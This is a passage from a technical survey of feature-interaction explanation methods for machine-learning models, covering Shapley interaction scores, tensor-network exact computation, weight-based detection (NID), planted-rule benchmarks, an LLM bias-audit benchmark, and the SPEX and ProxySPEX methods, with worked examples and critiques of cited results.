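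They tried this on real machine-learning tasks and on artificial value functions, each containing a single interaction among a varying number of features. The fit generally improved as the explanation included larger groups, and became exact when it included all groups. On the real tasks, adding just pairs gave a much better fit than Shapley values alone. In the artificial cases, interactions among more features were harder to reproduce, and where these dominate, an explanation must include larger groups to fit well.

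Faith-Shap improved with every added order, as it must, because it minimises this error. k-SII and Shapley–Taylor don't always improve. A product of ten features at (1, 1, …, 1), with a baseline of zeros, shows why. Under k-SII with pairs, each pair gets 1/9 and each feature gets 1/10 − 1/2 = −0.4. For a subset of four features, the scores add up to −1.6 + 6/9 = −0.93, although the true output is 0. Summing the weighted squared errors over all subsets, and dividing by the total for Shapley values alone, gives:

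| Explanation | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Shapley values | 1 |
| Faith-Shap with pairs | 0.36 |
| Shapley–Taylor with pairs | 0.59 |
| k-SII with pairs | 1.05 |

Adding pairs to k-SII makes the fit slightly worse here. But Muschalik and colleagues found a consistent, strong improvement from pairwise k-SII on real tasks and recommend it as a default. Their finding suggests that a single very large interaction seldom dominates such tasks.

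The right interaction order also depends on what an analyst is explaining. In the examples that Muschalik and colleagues plotted, explanations of individual predictions involved mostly small groups of features. When they instead attributed a model's accuracy to its training examples, larger groups mattered more. A pairwise explanation that works for predictions may therefore work poorly for valuing training data.

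### Exact scores from compact models

Calculating all scores from a table of outputs takes 2ⁿ entries, so even 50 features would need about 10¹⁵. Some models have a structure that avoids this. Consider

(1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x₅₀).

The model (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂)…(1 + x₅₀) has only 50 factors, but multiplying it out gives 2⁵⁰ terms, each with coefficient 1. Researchers lose the advantage of the short factored form if they sample subsets of features or search for a few large interactions, because no interaction is larger than the others.

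A tensor train generalises the factored form. It replaces each factor with a small matrix that depends on one feature, and the output is the product of the matrices in order. The size of the matrices, called the rank, limits how much information can pass along the chain. If each feature has two possible values, a train with 50 features and rank 16 needs at most 25,600 numbers. A tensor network generalises this further by letting small arrays connect in any pattern, not just in a line.

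Exchanging sums and products reduces the computation. Summing a train's outputs over all combinations of feature values directly would take 2⁵⁰ terms. Because each matrix depends on only one feature, one can instead add the two matrices for each feature and then multiply the 50 results.

#### Sobol indices from a tensor train

Averages over independent inputs can be computed the same way. Pick-freeze, the estimation method from the section on Sobol indices, compares two inputs that share the features in a group and differ independently in the rest. For a tensor train, the average product of their two outputs can be computed without sampling by multiplying a chain of small matrices, one per feature.

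The product x₁x₂x₃, with mean 1 and variance 1 for each feature, is a train of rank one, so each matrix is a single number. A shared feature contributes the average of xᵢ², which is 2, and any other feature contributes 1 × 1. Subtracting the squared mean, which is 1, gives the variance explained by a group:

- one feature: 2 − 1 = 1
- two features: 4 − 1 = 3
- three features: 8 − 1 = 7

Subtracting the variances of smaller groups leaves 3 − 1 − 1 = 1 for each pair and 7 − 3 − 3 = 1 for the triple, the same values as before.

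In 2019, Rafael Ballester-Ripoll and colleagues introduced Sobol tensor trains, which compactly store the Sobol indices of all groups of features. The indices are exact for a model that is itself a tensor train with independent inputs. Engineers who study a simulator first have to fit a tensor train to its outputs, so the indices are exact only for the fitted train.

#### Shapley scores for the model itself

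In *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025) prove a similar result for Shapley values. If the model and the background distribution are both tensor trains over discrete features, their algorithm calculates exact Shapley values under marginal replacement in polynomial time, even if the background features are correlated. Many processors can also share the work by multiplying neighbouring matrices in the chain simultaneously.

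These scores are exact for the model itself, not for a fitted substitute. The result also covers decision trees, tree ensembles and linear models, which Marzouk and colleagues convert into tensor trains. It does not extend to arbitrary tensor networks, where they prove that computing the scores exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

Binarised neural networks have weights and activations that are all 1 or −1. Exact Shapley values are hard to compute even for such networks with one hidden layer, but become feasible if the layers are narrow. The computation needed to convert a network into a tensor train grows roughly as R^W, where W is the network's width and R is the number of matching inputs a unit needs to switch on. With R = 5 and W = 20, that is about 10¹⁴, and the networks people usually want to explain are much wider.

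Marzouk and colleagues cover only single features. Hasegawa and Okada extend the approach to Shapley–Taylor scores of any order. They write each score as a weighted sum of the value function's 2ⁿ entries and argue that the weights also form a tensor train of moderate rank. The scores would then be exact for the model, provided it has a compact tensor train.

Hasegawa and Okada's proof of this step contains an error. It moves the alternating signs of inclusion–exclusion into a separate factor, which is zero for every nonempty group, so all the weights would vanish. The conclusion can still be proved for any one group, because the weight of a subset depends only on a sign, which flips with each member of the group that is present, and on how many other features are present. A chain can track both as it passes along the features, with a rank no larger than about n. Hasegawa and Okada acknowledge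 a more practical limitation. They assume the model has already been written as a train, but finding one can take a lot of computation, and its rank may grow exponentially. They report no experiments.

#### A network built from ANDs

*HarsanyiNet* obtains exact scores by changing the network's architecture. Each unit takes input from selected units in earlier layers and outputs zero if any of them is zero. Tracing these connections back gives a group of network inputs for each unit. The unit's output depends only on this group and is zero if any member is at its baseline value of zero. The network's output is a weighted sum of all its units.

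A group's Möbius coefficient is the sum of the weighted units that share that group, however many features it contains. One run of the network therefore gives every nonzero coefficient, which is enough to calculate the Shapley values. For data tables, the researchers used three layers of 100 units, which can represent at most 300 interactions, while a census dataset with 12 features has 4,095 possible groups.

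The researchers compared the Shapley values from a single run with those from full enumeration. The differences were around 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷, the size of ordinary rounding errors. They also compared the network with ShapNet, an earlier architecture. Its shallow version gives exact values but only allows interactions among a few features, while its deep version allows larger interactions and loses exactness:

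| Classification accuracy | HarsanyiNet | Shallow ShapNet | Deep ShapNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 99.2% | 40.2% | 93.9% |
| Small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 89.3% | 20.5% | 73.5% |
| Census data | 84.6% | 84.1% | 84.7% |

Limiting the order of interactions made little difference on the census data, but the shallow network was very inaccurate on images. This suggests that image classifiers need interactions among many features, although the architectures also differ in other ways.

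The scores are exact for the trained HarsanyiNet, but they can't explain an already trained network with a different design. For images, an ordinary convolutional layer processes the input first, so the scores describe interactions among locations in that layer's output rather than among pixels.

#### TN-SHAP and its fitted substitute

TN-SHAP can be applied to existing models because it fits a tensor network, called a surrogate, to the model's behaviour near an input. It then calculates Shapley interaction scores from the surrogate (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026, *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks*). The surrogate is multilinear, possibly after each feature is transformed separately.

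To find the Shapley value of a feature, the method switches that feature on and off while multiplying all the others by a number t. For x₁x₂x₃ at (1, 1, 1), the difference for x₁ is t². In general, the difference is a polynomial in t, and the coefficient of tˢ is the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all groups that contain the feature and s others. Dividing that coefficient by s + 1 gives the feature its equal share, which is 1/3 in this example. With n features, n values of t are enough to find the polynomial. For a pair of features, the method evaluates the surrogate on four on/off combinations at each of n − 1 values of t, or 196 evaluations for 50 features.

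The printed algorithm multiplies the coefficient of tˢ by s!(n − s − 1)!/n! instead of dividing it by s + 1. The factorial weight is for the summed effects of adding the feature to subsets of size s. For f = x₁ with three features, the printed algorithm would give x₁ a score of 1/3, but the Shapley value of x₁ is 1.

Even with the right weights, the scores are exact only for the surrogate. Heidari and colleagues prove that if the surrogate's value function is within ε of the model's for every subset, a score for a group of k features is wrong by at most 2ᵏε. This bound doubles with each added feature, while the interactions often get smaller.

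They tested the method on a neural network trained on the diabetes data. The table shows the average cosine similarity between estimated and true scores, where 1 means that the two lists are proportional. KernelSHAP-IQ, the comparison method, samples subsets and queries the network directly:

| Order | TN-SHAP | KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.994 | 0.980 |
| 2 | 0.637 | 0.633 |
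| 3 | 0.143 | 0.175 |

For pairs, TN-SHAP was about as accurate as KernelSHAP-IQ and took about 4 milliseconds per input, or 69 including its share of the fitting time, compared with 633 for KernelSHAP-IQ. But neither method recovered the three-way interactions. A network with ten features has only 1,024 feature subsets, so evaluating all of them would have given the exact scores with about as many queries as KernelSHAP-IQ used.

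The surrogate does much better when the original function is also a tensor network. In one such test, a surrogate of rank 3 reproduced single-feature scores with an R² of 0.96 but three-way scores with an R² of only 0.74. At rank 5, the R² was at least 0.99 for all three orders. Higher orders need a larger rank, so accurate single-feature scores don't guarantee that a surrogate has captured the interactions.

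#### Back to stacked bilinear layers

Stacked bilinear layers also form a tensor network, but they use each input many times, so the results for tensor trains do not cover them directly. Some scores still take little compute because the layers have limited degree. Along the straight path that integrated gradients follow, the output of three bilinear layers is a polynomial of degree at most eight, and its slope with respect to any feature has degree at most seven. Gaussian quadrature, a standard rule for choosing points and weights, integrates this slope exactly with four points. Integrated Hessians integrate twice, so they need at most 16 points. These scores are exact for the network, up to rounding, and can be computed without listing its coefficients. However, they divide each higher-order term among features and pairs by a fixed rule, so they do not recover the separate coefficients.

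## Tests on functions and models whose interactions are known

When an interaction score does not match the rule that generated the training data, either the score or the model may be wrong. Researchers can tell these cases apart if they write the rule themselves. They first apply the explanation method directly to the rule, so any error must come from the method. They then train models on data generated by the rule and apply the method to those models. Errors that appear only in this second test may come from the models, which rarely learn a rule exactly.

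Heiß and colleagues took the first step when they tested SAILS, calling the true rule an "oracle predictor". In August 2026, Oh took both steps and compared several methods under the same conditions.

### Eight rules and three kinds of model

Oh's rules have eight features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Every rule ignores some of them:

| Scenario | Rule |
|---|---|
| Additive | x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄ |
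| One pair | x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄ |
| Suppressor | 2x₁ − 5x₁x₂ + x₃ |
| Two pairs | 3x₁x₂ − 3x₃x₄ + x₅ |
| Exclusive-or | (x₁ XOR x₂) + 0.5x₃ |
| Three-way | 10x₁x₂x₃ |
| Conditional | 4x₁x₂ if x₅ is above 0.5, otherwise x₁ |
| Correlated | as "one pair", but x₁ and x₃ have a correlation of about 0.8 |

For each rule, Oh trained a random forest, a boosted-tree model and a neural network on 3,000 noisy rows, then explained 20 other rows. Oh ran this five times, each with a different random seed. Because there were only eight features, Oh could calculate k-SII from all 256 subsets instead of a sample, using marginal replacement.

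If a rule has k interacting pairs, precision is the share of the k highest-scoring pairs that really interact. The table gives averages over the seven scenarios with interactions. Its last row is in standard deviations of the output.

| | True rule | Random forest | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-SII, precision | 1.000 | 0.944 | 0.943 | 0.948 |
| Oh's own method, precision | 0.998 | 0.891 | 0.911 | 0.856 |
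| H-statistic, precision | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.543 | 0.152 |
| Largest k-SII score for an absent pair | 0 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.022 |

k-SII made no ranking errors on the true rules, but on the trained models about one in twenty of its top-ranked pairs was wrong. When Oh averaged the size of each pair's score over many rows, k-SII ranked the true pairs first in every scenario and for every model.

Single rows are probably harder because a product's score is close to zero whenever either feature is near its mean. On the true rule, absent pairs score exactly zero, so a true pair ranks above them even when its score is tiny. In a trained model, absent pairs can score up to about 3% of the output's standard deviation, which is enough to outrank a true pair in such a row.

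The size of a score was less reliable than its rank. In a separate check on a random forest, Oh redrew the background data ten times, and the k-SII scores of true pairs varied with a standard deviation equal to 31% of their average.

### Why the H-statistic failed

Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu published the H-statistic in 2008. For each pair of features, it averages the model's predictions at every combination of the pair's values, with the other features taken from real rows. H² is the share of the variation in these averages that no sum of two single-feature curves can reproduce.

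Gao and Sun show how this share can mislead. Let Δ be the variance due to the pair's interaction and M the variance due to the two features separately, so that H² = Δ/(M + Δ). Suppose the true rule is 10x₁ + x₁x₂, where every feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability, and a trained model adds an error of 0.001x₃x₄. For the true pair, x₁ and x₂, Δ = 1 and M = 100, so H² = 1/101. For the false pair, x₃ and x₄, Δ = 0.000001 and M = 0, so H² = 1. The false pair ranks first, and would even if the error were a thousand times smaller.

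In Gao and Sun's tests on boosted trees, H² put 48% of the true pairs in its top 15, while ranking by Δ alone put 88% there. Most of the false pairs in the top 15 of H² joined two features that the rule did not use. This probably happened in Oh's experiment too, since his rules leave three to five features unused and features seldom have zero effect in a neural network. On the true rules, unused features have no effect, so these false pairs cannot arise.

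### Correlation in the tests

In Oh's correlated scenario, marginal replacement found the true pair more accurately than conditional replacement. Oh tried conditional replacement only with his own method, which computes a pair's second difference with the other features held at their actual values. With conditional replacement, the method's precision was 0.79 on the random forest and 0.84 on the other two models, but stayed at 1.000 on the true rule.

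Unlike the version in the section on correlated inputs, this version of conditional replacement cannot create interactions in an additive model. It takes the replacements for both features from the same similar row, so the model's four outputs cancel for every row. Precision probably falls instead because the second difference of a real product is small when the replacement values are close to the actual ones, and the trained model's spurious interactions can exceed it.

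Correlated features can also cause the model itself to learn false interactions. Gao and Sun generated data from a rule containing the product of two features, and added a noisy copy of each feature with a correlation of 0.9. Boosted trees learned the true interaction, but also weaker ones involving the copies. In 19 of 20 runs, two of these false pairs reappeared in a second model trained on separate rows. A neural network usually avoided them, and in 56 of 60 runs only the true pair passed the same test. An exact explanation of the boosted trees would have to include the false pairs, because the trees use them.

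### One score for two kinds of logic

Even a correct score can leave out how two features interact, as in Oh's example of an OR with both features on and an AND with only x₁ on. Each feature is on in half of the background data, independently of the other. Marginal replacement gives:

| Features kept | none | x₁ | x₂ | both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR, both on | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25 |
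| AND, only x₁ on | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25 = −0.25 |

Switching x₁ off would not change the output in either case. Oh calls x₁ redundant in the OR and gated in the AND. The difference matters to anyone who wants to change the output, because switching x₂ on would make the AND true, while the OR becomes false only if both features are switched off.

The score of x₁ by itself does not distinguish the OR from the AND either, since it is +0.25 in both. The score of x₂ does, since it is 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 in the OR and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 in the AND.

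Oh tested this on trained models by measuring how often different sets of k-SII scores gave the right label for x₁. Besides redundant and gated, the possible labels included amplified, reversed and standalone, meaning the other features make no difference.

| Scores used | Redundant cases | Gated cases | All cases, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ and its pair with x₂ | 0% | 0% | 49–50% |
| x₁, its pairs, and the combined score of all other features | 89% | 73% | 88–91% |
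| x₁, its pair with x₂, and the sign of x₂'s own score | 99% | 75% | 91–94% |

The zeros are somewhat harsh, because always answering "redundant" would have got every redundant case right. But the sign and size of these two scores alone can't separate the two kinds of case. Adding the combined score of the other features fixes most of this, even without knowing which feature is the partner. Oh's own method, which measures the effect of the remaining features directly, reached 86–88% overall. So a full set of Shapley scores contains the information, but an analyst who reads only the pair's score will miss it.

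### Reading interactions from ordinary weights

Researchers tried to read interactions from weights before they had bilinear layers. *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017) introduced Neural Interaction Detection (NID) for ordinary ReLU networks. NID relies on the fact that two features can interact only if both feed into the same hidden unit. If their paths meet only in the final weighted sum, the network just adds their effects.

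NID looks for common units in the first layer. For unit s, let wᵢ and wⱼ be the weights on features i and j, and let zₛ measure the unit's possible influence on the output. To get zₛ, NID takes the absolute values of all the weights in later layers and multiplies the matrices together. The pair's score is

Σₛ zₛ · min(|wᵢ|, |wⱼ|).

The smaller weight counts because a unit that almost ignores one feature can hardly make it interact with another.

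#### Why NID gives a ranking

The score has no exact coefficient to recover, because the interaction of two features in a ReLU unit depends on the input. Tsang and colleagues approximated one by finding the quadratic function that best fits ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂) when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The size of its coefficient on x₁x₂ is the smaller weight times a factor between 0.6 and 0.75, which supports using the minimum. But if the inputs range from −10 to 10, the coefficient is a tenth as large, whereas in a bilinear layer it is the same for any range.

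The sum over units brings in further errors. Taking absolute values discards signs, so interactions that cancel in the network add up in the score. For example,

ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(−x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + x₂,

which is additive, yet NID gives the pair a score of 1 + 1 = 2. Tsang and colleagues mention this kind of cancellation and consider exact cases very unlikely in practice. NID can also miss an interaction that starts in a later layer. If one first-layer unit computes ReLU(x₁), another computes ReLU(x₂), and a second-layer unit computes the ReLU of their sum minus 1, the two features interact. No first-layer unit receives both, so their score is zero.

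#### The 2017 tests

Tsang and colleagues trained networks on ten invented functions of ten features, known as F1 to F10, which mix products, exponentials, logarithms and other terms. They scored each method by AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen interacting pair above a randomly chosen non-interacting one. NID averaged 0.92, the H-statistic 0.76, and Additive Groves, a much slower method based on regression trees, 0.87. The comparison slightly favours NID, because the researchers chose its averaging function, the minimum, over five others by testing them on the same ten functions.

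These tests cannot separate the method's errors from the network's, because NID needs a network's weights and so nobody can apply it to the true rule itself. For example, the function F6 contains the term √(x₈² + x₉² + x₁₀²), which a sum of three single-feature curves approximates well. When the researchers added small separate networks for single-feature effects, the model learned the term mostly as such a sum, and NID's AUC on F6 fell from 0.98 to 0.70. The low scores for pairs of these three features may well have described the network correctly, but they counted as errors.

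Another test used a rule that a single bilinear layer could represent exactly, a weighted sum of 1,000 features plus a quadratic form xᵀWx with 950 interacting pairs. NID's ranking separated the interacting pairs from the others with an AUC of 0.984. NID could not recover the entries of W, which a bilinear layer that had learned the rule would contain in its weights.

NID also had trouble with larger groups. It often reported x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃, which contains only pairs, as one three-way interaction.

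#### What followed

In 2020, Tsang and two co-authors turned to finding interactions by changing a network's inputs. Researchers still use F1 to F10, and Gao and Sun's comparison from November 2026 includes them among twelve test functions. They applied three methods to the same neural networks and measured how many of the true pairs each put in its top 15:

| Method | What it uses | True pairs in the top 15 |
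|---|---|---|
| NID | weights | 67% |
| Integrated Hessians | second derivatives | 94% |
| Gao and Sun's interaction strength | predictions | 95% |

For ordinary networks, querying the model identified the interactions in the rule considerably better than NID did by reading the weights. The comparison may be a little unfair to NID, because these networks used SoftPlus and Tsang and colleagues had mainly studied ReLU networks.

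Some of the "true" pairs in these functions barely interact. Gao and Sun calculated the strength of all 104 pairs in F1 to F10 directly from the formulas. Forty had strengths below 2% of the function's standard deviation, and 38 of those came from counting an interaction among three or more features as several pairs. The other two had no interaction over the range of inputs used. A term such as |x₁ + x₂| is additive if neither feature can be negative. A method that ranks such pairs low is penalized for an accurate result.

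### Interactions planted in language-model answers

Invented formulas are much simpler than a language model's behaviour. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from language models' real answers. They wrote 10,000 descriptions of fictional people in India, varying six attributes, including gender, age, religion and caste. Language models then rated each person on 82 questionnaire items about personality, anxiety and depression. The study tested whether a model treats a combination of two attributes differently from what each attribute alone would predict.

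Rahul and colleagues made data with known interactions from the answers of three models. They split each answer into an overall average, a shift for each of the person's six attributes, and a remainder. Randomly flipping the sign of the remainder removes any interaction but keeps the separate effects and the amount of noise. They then added interactions by shifting the answers about everyone with a chosen pair of attributes by a known amount.

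Many audits count a combination of attributes as an interaction if it lies further from the average than either attribute does alone. Suppose a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression. If the effects simply add, a Muslim woman lies √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the average, further than either attribute alone, so the audit reports an interaction that does not exist. On data with nothing planted, this criterion with its usual significance test wrongly flagged an average of 66 of 738 combinations. The researchers' own method, Addis, instead measures the distance from an additive prediction and wrongly flagged an average of 0.09.

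The next table compares Addis with a regression that tests each questionnaire item separately. Recall is the share of planted interactions that a method found, and precision is the share of its findings that were correct.

| Planted interactions | Addis: recall | Addis: precision | Regression: recall | Regression: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern copied from real answers | 84% | 0.99 | 76% | 0.98 |
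| In one questionnaire item only | 53% | 0.98 | 97% | 0.53 |
| Answers rounded, interactions twice as large | 78% | 0.72 | 59% | 0.20 |

The first row favours Addis because the pattern came from Addis's analysis of the real answers. The last row is the most realistic, since questionnaire answers are whole numbers. Addis detected only 30% of the original-size interactions in rounded answers.

Rounding also creates interactions. If a score starts at 2.2 and two attributes each add 0.2, either one alone gives 2.4, which rounds to 2, but both together give 2.6, which rounds to 3. The attributes interact in the rounded answers even though their effects on the underlying score are additive, much as effects can be additive in log-odds but not in probabilities. When no interactions were planted, Addis flagged at least one combination in 20% of the rounded datasets, or 40% if the larger interactions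 created by rounding count as errors.

The researchers planted these interactions in tables of answers, and no language model computed them. The benchmark therefore tests whether a statistical method can find a joint effect in noisy answers, but provides little evidence about whether a score describes a network's function. The study's separate evidence on that comes from real answers, where the strongest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation. When Rahul and colleagues changed only those two attributes in otherwise identical descriptions, the interaction appeared again in all 13 open models, so in those models it must come from the two labels and not from other differences between the people described.

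### The missing comparison with bilinear weights

A brief literature search found no study that trains a bilinear layer and compares the interactions in its weights with Shapley or Sobol estimates for the same model. In the closest work it found, Heidari and colleagues fitted tensor networks to imitate a model's outputs, so their scores do not come from the original model's weights. Pearce and colleagues compared a bilinear network's weights with the secret labelling rule in the digit task. Gao and Sun compared NID, which computes its scores from weights, with Integrated Hessians, but they used ordinary networks, where NID can only approximate the interactions.

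Such a study would fill a gap in Oh's design. When k-SII ranks a wrong pair first in a trained model, Oh can compare the score with the rule but not with the interactions the model learned. In a bilinear layer, the weights give those interactions exactly. Comparing the weights with the rule would measure the model's error, and comparing the scores with the values calculated from the weights would measure the explanation method's error.

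Five of Oh's eight rules are quadratic, so a bilinear layer with biases could represent them exactly. For x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃x₄, a perfectly trained layer would have an entry of 2.5 for x₃ and x₄ on each side of the diagonal of its interaction matrix, and k-SII should return 5(x₃ − ½)(x₄ − ½) for that pair. This agreement follows from algebra when the features are independent. Experiments still need to measure how much error comes from noisy training data, a limited set of background rows, and correlated features.

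## Faithfulness tests when the true interactions are unknown

Nobody knows which interactions a language model uses when it processes a film review. A 100-word review has about 10³⁰ subsets of words, too many to try them all and calculate exact scores. Planted rules help only with models trained on those rules. For other models, researchers test an explanation by using it to predict how the output changes when they remove parts of the input. One common test measures how well a short list of interactions predicts the output on new masked inputs. Another removes the features the explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes.

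### Predicting the output on fresh masks

For the prediction test, researchers draw random subsets of features to keep, replace the rest, and run the model. They add up the explanation's scores for each subset and compare the sum with the model's output. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the predictions) / (variance of the outputs).

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means that the explanation does no better than always predicting the average output. R² can be negative even when the Shapley values are exactly right. For exclusive-or with both features on and a baseline of zeros, the four masks give outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 0. Both Shapley values are zero, so their sum predicts 0 for every mask. The mean squared error is 0.5 and the variance of the outputs is 0.25, so R² is −1.

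If each feature is independently kept or masked with equal probability, a list of effects with exactly the right sizes has an R² equal to the sum of their Sobol indices. For "not" and "bad", the best additive explanation has an R² of 0.35, and adding their interaction raises it to 1. A gap like this is good evidence that interactions affect the output on masked inputs. But R² measures the fit of the whole list, so it hardly changes if a small interaction is wrong or missing.

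### Removing the highest-ranked features

The removal test removes the r features whose removal should change the output most, according to the explanation. The score is the actual change divided by the size of the original output. When r is small, the altered input stays closer to the original than a randomly masked input does.

Interactions can improve the choice of which features to remove. Suppose a model computes (x₁ OR x₂) + 0.6x₃ and all three features are on, so the output is 1.6. The best additive fit over random masks gives x₁ and x₂ weights of 0.5 each and x₃ a weight of 0.6. If we use these weights to choose the two features whose removal should lower the output most, we remove x₃ and either x₁ or x₂, and the output falls by only 0.6. If we also account for the interaction between x₁ and x₂, we remove those two, and the output falls by 1.

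A good removal score doesn't establish that the interactions are correct. If a model multiplies x₁ and x₂, an explanation that adds them leads the test to remove the same features, so it gets the same score. The test also can't tell whether the output changed because the model lost evidence or because the altered input was unusual.

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in how they replace missing features. The researchers measured how fast a model's confidence fell as they deleted top-ranked features and how fast it rose as they put them back. No version came first on every measure. They also collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. Scores on the automatic tests did not predict which explanations people found clear, and explanations raised people's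 confidence without making their decisions more accurate. The study covered only single-feature scores, but the same tests are standard for interactions.

### SPEX

Methods that score every group up to a chosen size become impractical beyond a few dozen features. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) scales to inputs of more than 1,000 features by searching for a few large interactions without listing the rest.

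They write the model's output as a sum of parity patterns. The pattern for a set of features is 1 when a mask keeps an even number of them and −1 when it keeps an odd number. The weight on each pattern is its Fourier coefficient, which is the average over all masks of the output times the pattern. For the film-review example, let p be −1 if the mask keeps "not" and 1 if it removes it, and let q be the same for "bad". The four outputs are then

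−0.375 − 0.625p + 0.125q + 0.875pq.

With both words present, this gives −0.375 + 0.625 − 0.125 + 0.875 = 1, as it should. The pair's coefficient, 0.875, is a quarter of the second difference, 3.5. In a longer text, the coefficient is a quarter of the second difference averaged over all ways of masking the other words.

Fourier coefficients convert exactly into the other scores. For example, the Möbius coefficient of a group S is (−2)^|S| times the sum of the Fourier coefficients of S and every set that contains it. Kang and colleagues search for Fourier coefficients because averaging keeps small output errors small, whereas the alternating sums behind Möbius coefficients can amplify them.

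#### Finding the large coefficients

The search starts with a family of 256 masks, made by combining eight random masks in every possible way. With so few masks, many sets of features have the same pattern across them. A Fourier transform of the 256 outputs therefore returns 256 totals, each the sum of the coefficients of all the sets that share a pattern.

These totals are useful only if large coefficients are rare. If 80 large coefficients fall into the 256 totals at random, about 73% of them will be the only large coefficient in their total. The small coefficients in each total act as noise.

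To find out which set is behind a total, Kang and colleagues repeat the 256 queries after flipping a chosen group of features in every mask, removing those that were kept and restoring those that were removed. The total changes sign if the set contains an odd number of the flipped features, so each round gives a yes-or-no answer about the set. Flipping one feature at a time would take 1,000 rounds for a 1,000-word text. If the groups are chosen with a BCH code, a kind of error-correcting code, 55 rounds are enough to identify any set of up to five features. Noise can make some answers wrong. Decoding still works if the number of wrong answers plus the number of features in the set is at most five, so a pair can be identified despite three wrong answers.

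The program then estimates the coefficient, subtracts it from the totals it contributed to, and tries again, since the subtraction may leave another large coefficient alone in its total. It uses three families of masks because two coefficients that share a total in one family usually don't in another. Adding one unflipped round to the 55 gives 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 queries for a text of about 1,000 to 2,000 words. A text of 12 to 36 words takes 21,504.

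#### Results

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews using DistilBERT and on two question-answering datasets using a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. HotpotQA requires combining facts from several articles, and DROP requires operations such as counting and sorting. The table gives the average R² on 10,000 random masks per input. The last column shows the result for the best method that scores every group up to a fixed size, where the researchers could run one.

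| Task and input size | SPEX | Best single-feature method | Best exhaustive method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 16–31 words | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Film reviews, 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 | – |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | – |
| HotpotQA, 16–31 sentences | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| HotpotQA, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | – |
| DROP, 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 | – |

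SPEX predicted the output better than single-feature methods at every size, and for the longest reviews it needed only about 82 coefficients on average. Where exhaustive methods were feasible, the best of them did about as well or slightly better, so SPEX's main advantage is scale. On the longest DROP passages, its interactions left 45% of the variance unexplained. That remainder could be a few large interactions that the search missed or thousands of small ones, and R² doesn't distinguish between the two.

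In the removal test on long inputs, SPEX also found more influential sets of features than single-feature methods. In HotpotQA, people have marked the sentences needed to answer each question. Among interaction methods limited to three features, SPEX recovered the most marked sentences at every number of queries tried. This is encouraging, but it compares the explanation with what people need, and a model may reach the right answer in a different way.

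A more direct check used a trick version of the trolley problem, in which the trolley is heading away from the five people and there is no reason to pull the lever. The last sentence adds that pulling it might cause strain. The Llama model answered correctly only 11.8% of the time. Its most negative Shapley values were on words such as "pulling" and "lever", whereas SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the last sentence. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This is a single example and a modest gain, but the shortened question is one a person might really ask, unlike most randomly masked text.

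### ProxySPEX and the fitted trees

Tens of thousands of queries per explanation are expensive for a large model. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, matched the R² of SPEX with about a tenth as many. The method has four steps:

1. Mask the input at random and record the model's output each time.
2. Train gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the output from the mask.
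3. Calculate the trees' Fourier coefficients exactly and keep the largest. About 200 were enough in the tasks tested.
4. Refit those coefficients to the recorded outputs, if this improves predictions on held-out masks.

The third step works upwards from the leaves. At a split on feature i, suppose a set S has coefficient l in the branch where i is missing and k in the branch where i is present. In the combined tree, S then has coefficient (l + k)/2, and S with i added has coefficient (l − k)/2.

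Butler and colleagues used 2 to 8 times n·log₂(n) masks for an input with n features, or about 6,900 to 27,700 masks for a 400-word review. On 1,000 new masks, ProxySPEX's R² was roughly 15% to 25% higher than that of LASSO, a regression that gives each feature one coefficient and sets many of them to zero. In the removal test, removing the features ProxySPEX chose also changed the output more.

The same removal test works on parts of a model. Butler and colleagues treated the 96 attention heads in three layers of a Llama model as features, and the model's accuracy on 120 history questions as the output. They switched off random sets of heads 5,000 times, then used ProxySPEX and LASSO to decide which heads to keep. On the remaining questions, the models pruned with ProxySPEX were more accurate. Because these questions were new, the result is good evidence that the interactions between heads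 were more than noise in the first 120 answers.

#### Why trees work well here

Trees suit this task because when a set of features has a large interaction, its subsets tend to have large interactions too. Butler and colleagues took the feature sets with the largest Fourier coefficients for 20 inputs from each of two tasks, then dropped one feature at a time from each set. More than 80% of the smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest.

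Some of this hierarchy comes from describing the function with Fourier coefficients, which measure parities of features. An AND of three features has Fourier coefficients of equal size on all eight subsets, so a model that computed only this AND would look perfectly hierarchical. In Möbius coefficients, the same function has one three-way term and no smaller ones. Hierarchy in the Fourier coefficients therefore doesn't show that the model builds larger interactions out of smaller ones.

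Trees have difficulty fitting parities because they choose one feature to split on at a time, and in a parity of five features, no single feature changes the average output. Butler and colleagues built a function from ten such parities, and the trees predicted it poorly. The researchers warn that interactions found in unfaithful trees may not represent the model.

### ProxySHAP and error against exact values

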